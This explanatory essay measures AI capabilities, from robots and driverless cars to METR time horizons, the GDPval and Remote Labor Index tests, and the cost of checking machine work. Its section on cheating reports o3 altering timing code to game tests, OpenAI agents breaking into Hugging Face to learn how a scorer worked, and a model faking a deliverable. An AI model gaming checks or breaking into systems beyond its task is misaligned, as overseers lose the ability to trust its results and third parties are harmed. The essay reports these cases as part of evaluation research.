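*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared how models and people rate about 4,442 words. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini rated the words on 18 scales, using instructions that matched those given to people in two earlier surveys. Seven scales covered qualities such as emotional value and how easy a thing is to imagine. Six covered how much people experience the thing through a particular sense, such as a flower through smell, and five covered how much they experience it through actions of a particular body part.

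People don't agree perfectly with one another, so the researchers used the agreement between two people as the standard. They made one comparison per scale for each model.

| Kind of scale | Comparisons | No sign that the model agreed less with people than they did with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Neither senses nor movement | 28 | 16 |
| Senses | 24 | 4 |
| Movement | 20 | 2 |

GPT-4 accounted for all six matches on senses and movement. Its developers had trained it on pictures as well as text, and it improved most over GPT-3.5 on scales related to vision. That suggests pictures helped, but the two models differ in other ways. Gemini also trained on pictures, yet it didn't reach the human standard on any of the sensory or movement scales. Xu and colleagues say the gap in movement may have arisen because people seldom describe their movements in words, or because learning about movement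 requires a body.

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, closed much of the gap without giving a model a body. They trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings, and its match with people's pattern of similarities between words rose from 0.19 to 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match. Training on Dutch ratings also improved its English ratings. But training on questions and answers about the senses helped much less, so the model may mainly have learned how people complete this kind of survey.

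Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, see language models as a way to separate what language and the senses each contribute to concepts. The ratings are much less informative about usefulness, because a model may misjudge how much people use their torsos when they deal with flowers and still write a good letter to a florist.

### Moravec's paradox

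A florist also has to cut stems and tie bouquets. In 1988 Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), Moravec argues that evolution made human brains better at recognising things and finding their way around than at arithmetic. Our ancestors needed the first two skills to find food, escape predators, mate and protect their young, and hundreds of millions of years of selection made their brains extremely good at them. There was no such selection for arithmetic. People visualise numbers as complicated shapes, and Moravec estimates that they use hundreds of billions of neurons for minutes to do what a few hundred, suitably rewired, could do in milliseconds.

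This explains why walking feels easier than long division, but a skill's age doesn't reliably predict when machines will acquire it. Vision is far older than language, yet networks could label photographs well before they could hold a conversation. The supply of training data explains that order at least as well as age does. The internet had plenty of labelled pictures and text, but hardly any recordings of the forces in a plumber's hands.

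Moravec expected that by 2010 there would be robots as big as people that could be programmed for almost any simple chore, using computers that ran at 5,000 MIPS. Computers reached that speed in time, but no such robots existed. Moravec had also said that if robots still lacked some skills once their computers matched a whole brain, this would count against his view that computing power was the main obstacle. Even then, the robots could lack those skills because of their training or their hands.

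### From camera images to motor commands

Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns pictures and a written instruction into movements. One well-documented example is π0, which the company Physical Intelligence published in 2024. It has about 3 billion weights from a model trained on pictures and text, and another 300 million for producing movements. The company trained it on about 10,000 hours of robot data, largely recordings of people operating robots. With a two-armed robot folding a shirt, it works like this:

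1. Three cameras, one with a view of the table and one on each wrist, take a picture. The program turns each picture into 256 tokens.
2. It adds the instruction "fold the shirt" and the current angles of the robot's joints.
3. The large network processes the pictures and words together, so that "shirt" can affect how it treats the cloth in the picture.
4. The smaller network starts with a sequence of 50 random movements. It adjusts them in ten rounds until they resemble what a human operator might do next.
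5. Motors carry out the first 25 movements in half a second. The cameras then take new pictures and the process starts again.

The calculation takes 73 milliseconds on a graphics card made for video games. The pictures and instruction come to about 800 tokens, and each token takes about two FLOP per weight. The model therefore uses roughly 5 × 10¹² FLOP per cycle, or 10¹³ FLOP/s at two cycles a second. That rate is a hundredth of Carlsmith's best guess for a brain, but twice what Moravec thought a robot would need to learn quickly by rehearsing tasks mentally, as a monkey does. The card is idle most of the time, so a faster one wouldn't make this model much more capable. A larger model might be more capable, and it would need more FLOP/s.

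The design also counts against one of LeCun's claims. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) quotes him calling language models "completely useless" for real signals such as video, and reports that he blames this for the lack of domestic robots. Most of π0's weights came from a model that had learned to connect pictures with language. Those weights gave π0's training a useful start, though they weren't enough to control a robot.

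### Unfamiliar homes

A robot that can fold a shirt on one table may fail in another room. In 2025 Physical Intelligence tested π0.5, the successor to its π0 model, in three homes that weren't in its training data. The model controlled a wheeled robot with two arms, which put dishes in sinks, clothes in laundry baskets and objects in drawers. The robot could work for 10 to 15 minutes on one general instruction because the model chose each next step.

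The model had trained on about 400 hours of data from robots in around 100 homes, along with much more data of other kinds. It did about as well in a new home as a version that had trained in that home, which is good evidence that it had learned more than the layout of particular rooms. But the company gave partial credit for each step, so we can't tell from the scores how often the model did the whole job properly.

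Independent results were weaker. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania ran more than 300 trials of a version of π0 on their own equipment in 2025. Without further training, it succeeded at roughly 20% to 50% of simple tasks, and it sometimes froze halfway through. The robot and tasks were different, so these results don't directly contradict the company's.

Later that year, Physical Intelligence trained another model, π*0.6, partly on its own attempts and on corrections by people who took over when it made mistakes. The company reported that this more than doubled the tasks completed per hour on some of the hardest jobs and roughly halved the failures. A robot running the model made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

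Commercial customers may want runs much longer than thirteen hours. Moravec found that they rejected mobile robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or rolled over an employee's foot. They would forgive a fault after about six months, of which thirteen hours is about 0.3%.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars provide the strongest evidence that a machine can do a physical job around the public. In 2024 Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied 25.3 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human at the wheel. The cars were responsible for two injury claims, while human drivers would have caused about 26 over the same distance. Waymo employees helped write the study, but the human baseline came from Swiss Re's claims data. Chance is very unlikely to explain such a large difference, although two claims are too few to say exactly how much safer the cars were.

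Injury claims don't reveal every kind of mistake. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. Federal regulators investigated, and Waymo recalled its software. In December a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and some Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo said its cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm it was safe to go. During the power cut, the cars sent so many requests at once that the replies were delayed.

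Brooks says that every driverless service so far has had people monitor the cars remotely and occasionally send them instructions. Their work affects the cost of the service and whether the machine can be said to do the whole job, but a remote worker who answers a question does much less than a driver.

Success at driving doesn't imply that robots will soon be able to do housework. A car has to control its steering and speed to avoid hitting things, while a household robot has to handle objects all day, often soft or slippery ones that move when touched.

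### Whether video can teach touch

Brooks argues that humanoid robots won't learn to use their hands by watching people. In 2025 the robot company Figure announced plans to teach its robots skills from first-person video, and Tesla was reportedly moving to training on video alone. Video shows where fingers go, but not how hard they press or whether an object has begun to slip.

His most vivid evidence is a pair of films from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised. She fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes about four times as long, though she has the same brain and can still feel the rest of her hand. Each fingertip has about 1,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, and the hand has about 17,000 in all.

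Brooks doubts that machine learning will succeed with hands, as some people expect, just because it succeeded with speech, pictures and text. He argues that engineers already had good ways to record and transmit all three so that another person could understand them, but have no comparable technology for touch. He also thinks many projects train networks to do the wrong thing. The networks learn to choose the robot's next action directly from what it senses now, whereas a person often follows a plan and uses touch to adjust it.

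One of Brooks's readers pointed to a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from other people's and wouldn't be enough for many factory or nursing jobs. A person with a normal sense of touch can pull the right object out of a bag pocket without looking.

Surgeons are a stronger counterexample. For over 20 years they sewed up patients with da Vinci surgical robots that gave them almost no sense of touch, and they learned to judge force by watching the tissue and thread. Vision can therefore replace touch in some very delicate work, at least for a trained person with a clear view.

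Machines have made some progress too. Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks, proposed 15 household challenges for humanoids, such as hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out. Physical Intelligence attempted several of them in late 2025 with a robot that had simple two-jaw grippers and no touch sensors. After extra training on each task, the robot could use a key and wash a greasy pan, and it succeeded in about half its attempts overall. This is evidence that such jobs don't always require touch. The robot also learned from people operating it, so the result doesn't show that video of human hands is enough to train a robot.

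Both sides have money at stake. Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and he says investors have asked why it bothers making them when humanoids will soon take over.

### How demonstrations mislead

A robot in a video may have a human operator. At a Tesla event in October 2024, humanoid robots chatted with guests and served drinks with remote help from employees. When the company 1X showed its household robot Neo to a *Wall Street Journal* reporter in 2025, an operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled it during the chores.

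Choosing which clips to show can mislead viewers even when the robot works by itself. If it succeeds 20% of the time, ten attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one good clip. A viewer who sees only that clip can't distinguish this robot from one that never fails. Speeding up the film also hides how slowly the robot moves.

The choice of task matters as well. Brooks quotes Holson's account of how teams usually train robots. An operator repeats a 10 to 30 second task hundreds of times, usually without feeling the forces on the robot's wrists or having fine control of its fingers. Holson guesses that the robot's movements are then accurate to one to three centimetres. That is accurate enough for folding towels but not for threading a needle, which may be one reason so many robots fold towels in videos.

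A more convincing demonstration would let an outsider choose the room and the objects on the day. The company would then publish video of every attempt at normal speed, including failures, and say when a person helped.

### The computer or the body

Remote operation is a useful experiment because it puts a human brain in charge of a robot's body, though advertisements that rely on it are misleading. If a skilled operator can do a job that the robot's own program can't, the body is good enough and the problem is the program. If the operator can't do it either, the problem is the hands, the sensors or the controls that connect the operator to the robot.

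In the Neo demonstration, the operator controlling the robot took about five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher. The operator could have done it by hand in seconds, so a better computer wouldn't have removed most of that delay. Surgical robots, by contrast, can sew well under a surgeon's control, so the obstacle to automatic surgery is largely writing the program and proving that it is safe.

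Moravec wrote that mechanical bodies were adequate for manual work and that the computer was the obstacle. Brooks says that nobody has made hands with jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial use. Both can be right, because Moravec was thinking of arms in car factories, while Brooks was considering humanoid companies' promise of robots that can do anything a person's hands can do.

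Walking robots can also fall on people, a danger that software can only partly reduce. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, has eight times the mass and falls twice as far, so a fall releases 16 times the energy. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot, and expects future "humanoids" to have wheels. An engineer at Agility Robotics, which makes the walking robot Digit, replied that factories can keep robots and workers apart while safer versions are developed. That may work in a warehouse, but not for robots that help people out of bed.

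Batteries limit how much computing a robot can carry. Figure's latest humanoid in 2025 had a 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery. A Rubin accelerator, at about 2 kilowatts, would drain it in 70 minutes even if the robot never moved, while a 20-watt brain could run on it for almost five days. A robot can instead send its camera images to a computer elsewhere, which added only 13 milliseconds to each cycle in Physical Intelligence's tests of π0. But then it depends on a good connection, which it may not have in a basement.

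## Measuring usefulness on real work

A bookkeeper, a programmer or an animator can do the whole job on a laptop. A machine needs no hands for such work, so we can compare it with a person by whether it delivers something people would accept and use. There are several ways to test this, but the easiest tests to run are the least like a real job.

| Measure | What the tester holds fixed | What it leaves out |
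|---|---|---|
| Isolated questions | The question and the correct answer | Working out what needs doing, using files and tools |
| Long tasks | Clear instructions, tools and an automatic score | Colleagues, knowledge of the project, matters of judgement |
| Complete freelance projects | The client's brief, the files and a professional's version | Talking to the client, teamwork, results that take months to appear |
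| Trials with workers | The job and the people, with and without AI | What the machine could do alone, whether anyone wants the extra output |
| Output of firms | Very little | A clear cause, since tools, staff and markets all change at once |

Isolated questions are easy to score, but the answers may be in the training data. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI, wrote new school arithmetic problems to match a popular public set. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, so they had probably memorised part of the old set. The leading models showed little difference. Even without memorisation, a score on isolated questions covers only a small part of a job, because somebody has already worked out what to ask.

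### How METR fits a time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. The model itself usually finishes several times faster than a person would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

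1. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.
2. It runs the model in a harness six times on each task, and a program scores the results.
3. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated and correct those scores.
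4. METR fits a curve that relates success to task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The curve has the form *p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ), where *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For GPT-5, METR put *h* at 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80% horizon at about 25 minutes, which makes *k* about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 would succeed 90% of the time at tasks of about nine minutes and 99% at tasks of half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more short tasks and a few broken tasks could change the result. The half-minute figure is therefore only an extrapolation, but the two-hour figure is still a poor guide for an employer who needs work to be right almost every time.

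A second attempt at a task helps less than a model's average success rate suggests, because the model fails some tasks every time. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, a second attempt raises overall success from 50% to 58%, provided someone picks the better result. If it had a 50% chance on every task, a second attempt would raise overall success to 75%.

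*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes in 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6's was about 12 hours in February 2026. METR's highest measurement on this set of tasks is at least 16 hours, for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. If that model's success-rate curve has the same shape as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon is about three hours.

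METR could give only a lower bound because its tasks had become too easy. A test needs plenty of tasks that a model fails to measure the model's limit. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 already ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the set has few very long tasks and that the times humans would need for them are more often guesses. Her colleague David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Lee, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026).

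In November 2026 METR published a new assessment with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relies on a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes continued exponential growth in some abilities and much weaker results on work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

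### What an hour of human time means

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

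The human times are also uncertain. METR averages only successful attempts, so a task that half the people failed can look as quick as one that everybody finished. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that counting the failures would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore much more reliable than any single horizon, unless METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which ErnestScribbler had no data to check.

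Another bias makes the horizons look longer than they would in an office. METR's professionals start each task with as little context as a new hire, while an employee already knows the code. On problems from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. At that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer 16 hours would take an insider between 53 minutes and 3.2 hours.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin goes further and argues that we can learn almost nothing from the measure about whether AI will replace workers. He points to differences METR itself lists between its tasks and real work: a program can score every METR task, nobody else is involved, resources are seldom scarce, and few tasks penalize mistakes. He also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. These are good reasons not to read a 16-hour horizon as two days of an employee's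 work, but they don't account for the growth. Models could do four-minute tasks in 2023 and can do twelve-hour ones now, so they have clearly improved at something, even if the tasks are tidy.

The tidiness of the tasks matters more for some kinds of work than for others. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating a computer by looking at the screen. Horizons also grew exponentially on these tasks, but they were roughly 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. Automatic scoring also overstates how useful a model's work is. In 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real programming tasks. Its code passed the automatic tests in 38% of them, but none of it was ready to use without further work, often because the model had left out documentation or proper tests.

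### Inside OpenAI

Data from a company's own work avoids some of these problems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents finish its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam concludes from these figures and similar ones from Google that the best-known forecasts badly overestimate what AI can do. He says that real work is far messier than METR's tests and that the gap between forecasts and reality widens every month. He is right about the current level of performance, since a success rate of 46% on tasks of about three hours implies a 50% horizon of roughly two and a half hours, far below 16 hours. But OpenAI's tasks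 are the work of people who already know the project, and the difference between insiders and newcomers could account for most of the shortfall.

Naam's claim about growth is harder to accept in general. If success falls with task length about as it did for GPT-5, the March figure implies a horizon of around 40 minutes. That would mean the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks doubled about every four months, which matches METR's recent trend. Naam measures growth at 80% success and only from June to October, so reliable performance may have improved more slowly than this.

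Neither calculation is reliable if the tasks changed. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) relays OpenAI's warning that its staff may have given the agents different work as the models improved. The success rate would rise even without better models if staff learned to delegate only what agents do well, but the figures would understate the improvement if staff began delegating harder tasks.

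Success rates also varied widely around the average. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 72% of those that involved answering technical questions. The rate was 35% for launching a training run and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. An employer who knew only the average would give agents too little monitoring work and too much of this coding work.

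### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two tests compare finished work from machines and professionals, and their results differ widely. One is GDPval, which OpenAI published in 2025. Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues chose 44 occupations in which most of the work is digital, from the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs, such as a legal brief, a nursing care plan or a sales presentation. Others in the same occupation then compared a model's version with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. At launch, they judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons.

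The Remote Labor Index (RLI) uses complete freelance projects (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started from the 64 categories of work on the freelance site Upwork and left out work that was physical, needed conversation with a client or a team, took a long time to judge, or wouldn't display in their grading software. They bought samples of past work from freelancers, usually with the client's original brief, and cut about 550 projects to 240 in 23 categories. The projects include animated advertisements, floor plans, jewellery designs, games and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours.

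Three graders compare the machine's files with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the machine's work as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. At launch the best agent, Manus, passed on 6 of 240 projects, or 2.5%. Those six were fairly cheap, together making up 1.2% of the total value.

Many failures were crude. Graders found that 45.6% of the files were of poor quality, 35.7% had missing parts and 17.6% were corrupted. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, and some houses changed shape between views. Agents did better at sound effects, logos, reports and interactive charts.

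The best published score is now much higher. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% (38 of 240 projects) for Anthropic's Fable 5. The Decoder gave 16.1%, an earlier figure based on fewer projects. With a sample this small, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 20%. Scale AI's public table, the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, had no higher score in July 2026, but the table predates several stronger models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis (2026) ranks second on its general index.

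The same OpenAI models have taken both tests, so the disagreement can't come from comparing different systems.

| Model | GDPval: as good as the professional or better | RLI: automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

GPT-5.5's low score on RLI doesn't seem to come from a whole project giving it more chances to fail. If a project had ten parts and GPT-5.5 did each acceptably 85% of the time, it would complete 20% of such projects, which is three times its actual score. Stronger evidence is that models do no worse on RLI projects that took people longer. Transcribing a piece of music is quick for a professional and beyond current models, whereas some digital art that takes a person hours takes a model minutes. For this reason, the Center for AI Safety doesn't calculate time horizons from RLI.

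The kind of work explains more of the difference between the GDPval and RLI results. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models produce well. RLI has far more video, sound and three-dimensional design, where a worker has to operate specialised programs and look at the result. GDPval's tasks also include all the information the model needs, and nobody has to revise the answer later. GDPval is therefore more relevant to a bank that wants a report, and RLI to an architect. Neither measures the whole economy, since both leave out conversation and physical work.

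The grading also differs, because GDPval's experts don't know which version is the machine's, while RLI's graders do. RLI's graders use the human version as the reference, so they may favour it. They take an average of 11.4 minutes per project, so they could also miss faults in the machine's work. Mazeika and colleagues report that graders agreed 94.4% of the time. But almost every project fails, and two people who rejected nearly all of them, choosing the exceptions at random, would agree about as often. The figure is therefore weak evidence that graders can recognise good work.

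The increase in RLI scores from 2.5% to 15.8% is only partly due to better models. The testers originally allowed $30 of computation per project. For the latest tests, they allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and up to 24 hours on a computer with over 30 professional programs. They also added a second agent that inspects the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision. The higher score is the fairer estimate of what these systems can do, but we can't tell from it how much of the gain came from the model.

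### Trials with workers

Most people use AI to help with a job rather than to do all of it. A randomised trial can measure how much it helps, because chance decides who gets the AI or when. The trial compares people with AI to people without it, so even a large benefit doesn't show that AI could replace anyone.

In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. The trial was small, and the slowdown could have been as little as 2%. The programmers' mistaken impression still matters, because many companies judge their AI tools by asking staff.

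METR repeated the experiment later that year with newer tools. Programmers from the original group took 18% less time with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, also with a wide interval. The results probably understate the benefit. Some programmers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR considered the data too unreliable to measure the speed-up and began redesigning the experiment.

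Other workers benefited from AI assistants earlier. Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues combined trials of 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Programmers with an AI assistant that suggested code completed 26% more tasks, and the less experienced gained most. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied 5,172 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, workers resolved 15% more problems an hour, and beginners again gained most. An assistant can pass on what good workers usually do, which helps a novice more than someone who has maintained the same program for years.

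### From more code to more products

Doing a task faster benefits a firm only if the rest of the work keeps up. Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared the code programmers produced with the software that reached users. As MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, they found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

A bottleneck could produce a gap of this size. Suppose a team spends 100 hours on a release, 36 on writing code and 64 on planning, reviewing and testing. If the team codes 2.8 times as fast, coding takes 13 hours and the whole release takes 77, so the team can make 30% more releases in the same time. Even if coding took no time, the team could make only 56% more releases. Machines may eventually speed up the other 64 hours of work too, but the flat downloads suggest that demand for new software is also limited.

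Research has a similar bottleneck in deciding what is worth doing and whether the result is sound. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original researchers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers turned out much the same. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that an agent can complete every technical stage and still produce nothing a scientist would use.

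Evidence from the AI companies is more favourable but harder to check. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. The estimate covers only abilities that are easy to measure. Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the public version, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain would have happened anyway.

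OpenAI asked its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its people. Given the results of METR's first trial, such answers are better evidence of how much people like a tool than of how much it speeds them up. The same staff said that most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra came from people.

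### An uneven profile of abilities

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues used psychologists' long-standing division of human intelligence into separate abilities to describe where machines fall short. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares machines with a well-educated adult on ten abilities, each worth ten points. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
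| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

The total score is less informative than the profile of individual scores. A person who scored 90 because she could not form new memories would be unable to hold most jobs, however well she did at everything else. The equal weights are also a choice, and a translator's employer would weight the abilities differently.

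Hendrycks and colleagues regard long contexts and document searches as ways of hiding poor memory. That is reasonable for a profile of the mind, but a workaround can still be useful, as when an accounts program looks up last month's correction in its notes. The scores also date from 2025, and GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games suggest that at least the reasoning score is out of date. The zero for storing memories is more likely to still be accurate, because the leading models still don't change their weights as people use them.

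The profile, strong in language but weak in vision, helps explain why the freelance scores are so low. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to agents that couldn't check their own work, especially when checking meant looking at a building from several angles or playing a game.

### Cheating, hidden help and weak tests

A machine can pass a test without doing the work. One RLI brief asked for a floor plan, a three-dimensional model and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator and a crude, misshapen model that had not been used to make the picture. A grader has to open the model to notice. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI agent as the grader, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders had passed 6.25%. The agent still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so an automatic grader may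 be adequate for comparing systems but not for deciding whether to use one for real work.

Models trained to earn high scores sometimes tamper with the scoring. In 2025 METR found that OpenAI's o3 had tried to cheat in about 30% of its runs on one set of research tasks, for instance by altering the code that timed its program. The most serious case so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR concluded that their main goal was to learn how the test's scorer worked. Some of these tricks are easy to catch by reading the record of a run, so METR's staff review suspicious successes by hand.

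Human help can also inflate results in a less obvious way. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that OpenAI's agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. If an agent does a four-hour task and an employee spends three hours checking and repairing the work, the company has saved one hour, but a record of completed tasks would show a full success.

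A test can also understate a machine's ability. At RLI's launch, GPT-5 passed 0.8% of projects when it worked by clicking on a screen and 1.7% when it typed commands, so the choice of harness roughly doubled its score. Mazeika and colleagues reported the higher figure. Budgets can lower scores too, because a model that runs out of money halfway through a project fails it whatever its ability.

Underestimates most often come from testing old models. People still cite METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down, although the programmers were using tools from early 2025. Careful trials take months to run and more months to publish, and by then companies have usually released better models. If time horizons (the length of tasks that models can complete) double every four months, a test of last year's best model understates this year's horizon by a factor of about eight.

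## The cost of a finished task

Moravec's condition that human-like machines must cost less than people was about the price of hardware. But an employer pays for finished work, and hardware is only part of the price of that work. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, matched people at the ARC-AGI-3 games but cost about 19 times as much per game as a volunteer who solved one.

### When a machine saves money

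Suppose a person charges *h* for a task, an attempt by a machine costs *a*, and checking the result costs *c*. If the check finds a failure, the person does the task from scratch. If the machine succeeds with probability *p* and the check is perfect, the average cost is

*a* + *c* + (1 − *p*)*h*

The person alone costs *h*, so the machine saves money when *p* is greater than (*a* + *c*)/*h*.

Let *h* be $100 and *a* be $5. If checking costs $20, the machine has to succeed more than 25% of the time to save money. If checking costs $80, it has to succeed more than 85% of the time. A machine that succeeds half the time lowers the average cost to $75 in the first case and raises it to $135 in the second.

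Even a free machine would have to succeed 20% of the time to save time if checking takes a fifth as long as doing the task, and 80% of the time if checking takes four-fifths as long. Cheaper tokens therefore hardly help where checking is slow. Checking is quick when a program can test the result, and slow when the checker has to repeat most of the reasoning, as with a legal opinion. OpenAI's agents succeed at 46% of its researchers' two- to four-hour tasks. At that rate, they save time on a three-hour task only if checking takes less than about 83 minutes. Checking can take longer if a failed attempt is worth repairing, because the person doesn't have to start again.

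Real checks also miss some failures. If a check catches 90% of failures and each one it misses does $2,000 of damage, a failure costs 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $2,000 = $290 on average. With checking at $20, the success rate needed to save money rises from 25% to about 74%.

People make undetected errors too, so a fair comparison should include them. If the person makes a $2,000 mistake in 2% of tasks, her mistakes add an average of $40 a task, which brings the cost of her work to $140. For a machine that succeeds 80% of the time, including her mistakes raises the saving from $17 a task to about $50.

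A very reliable machine may not need checking. At 80% reliability, the $20 check prevents $342 of loss per task. At 99% it prevents only $17, so the employer would do better to skip the check and accept an average cost of $25.

### What has become cheaper

The price of using a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*.

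Later studies measure different things. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated each model's capability from its benchmark scores and tracked the price per token at a fixed capability. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the price per token, so a model that reasons for longer counts as more expensive. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games.

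| What the buyer gets | Period | Change in price per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A token from the same model | January 2025 to July 2026 | Down 7% | Zhu |
| A token at fixed capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | Down 40% | Zhu |
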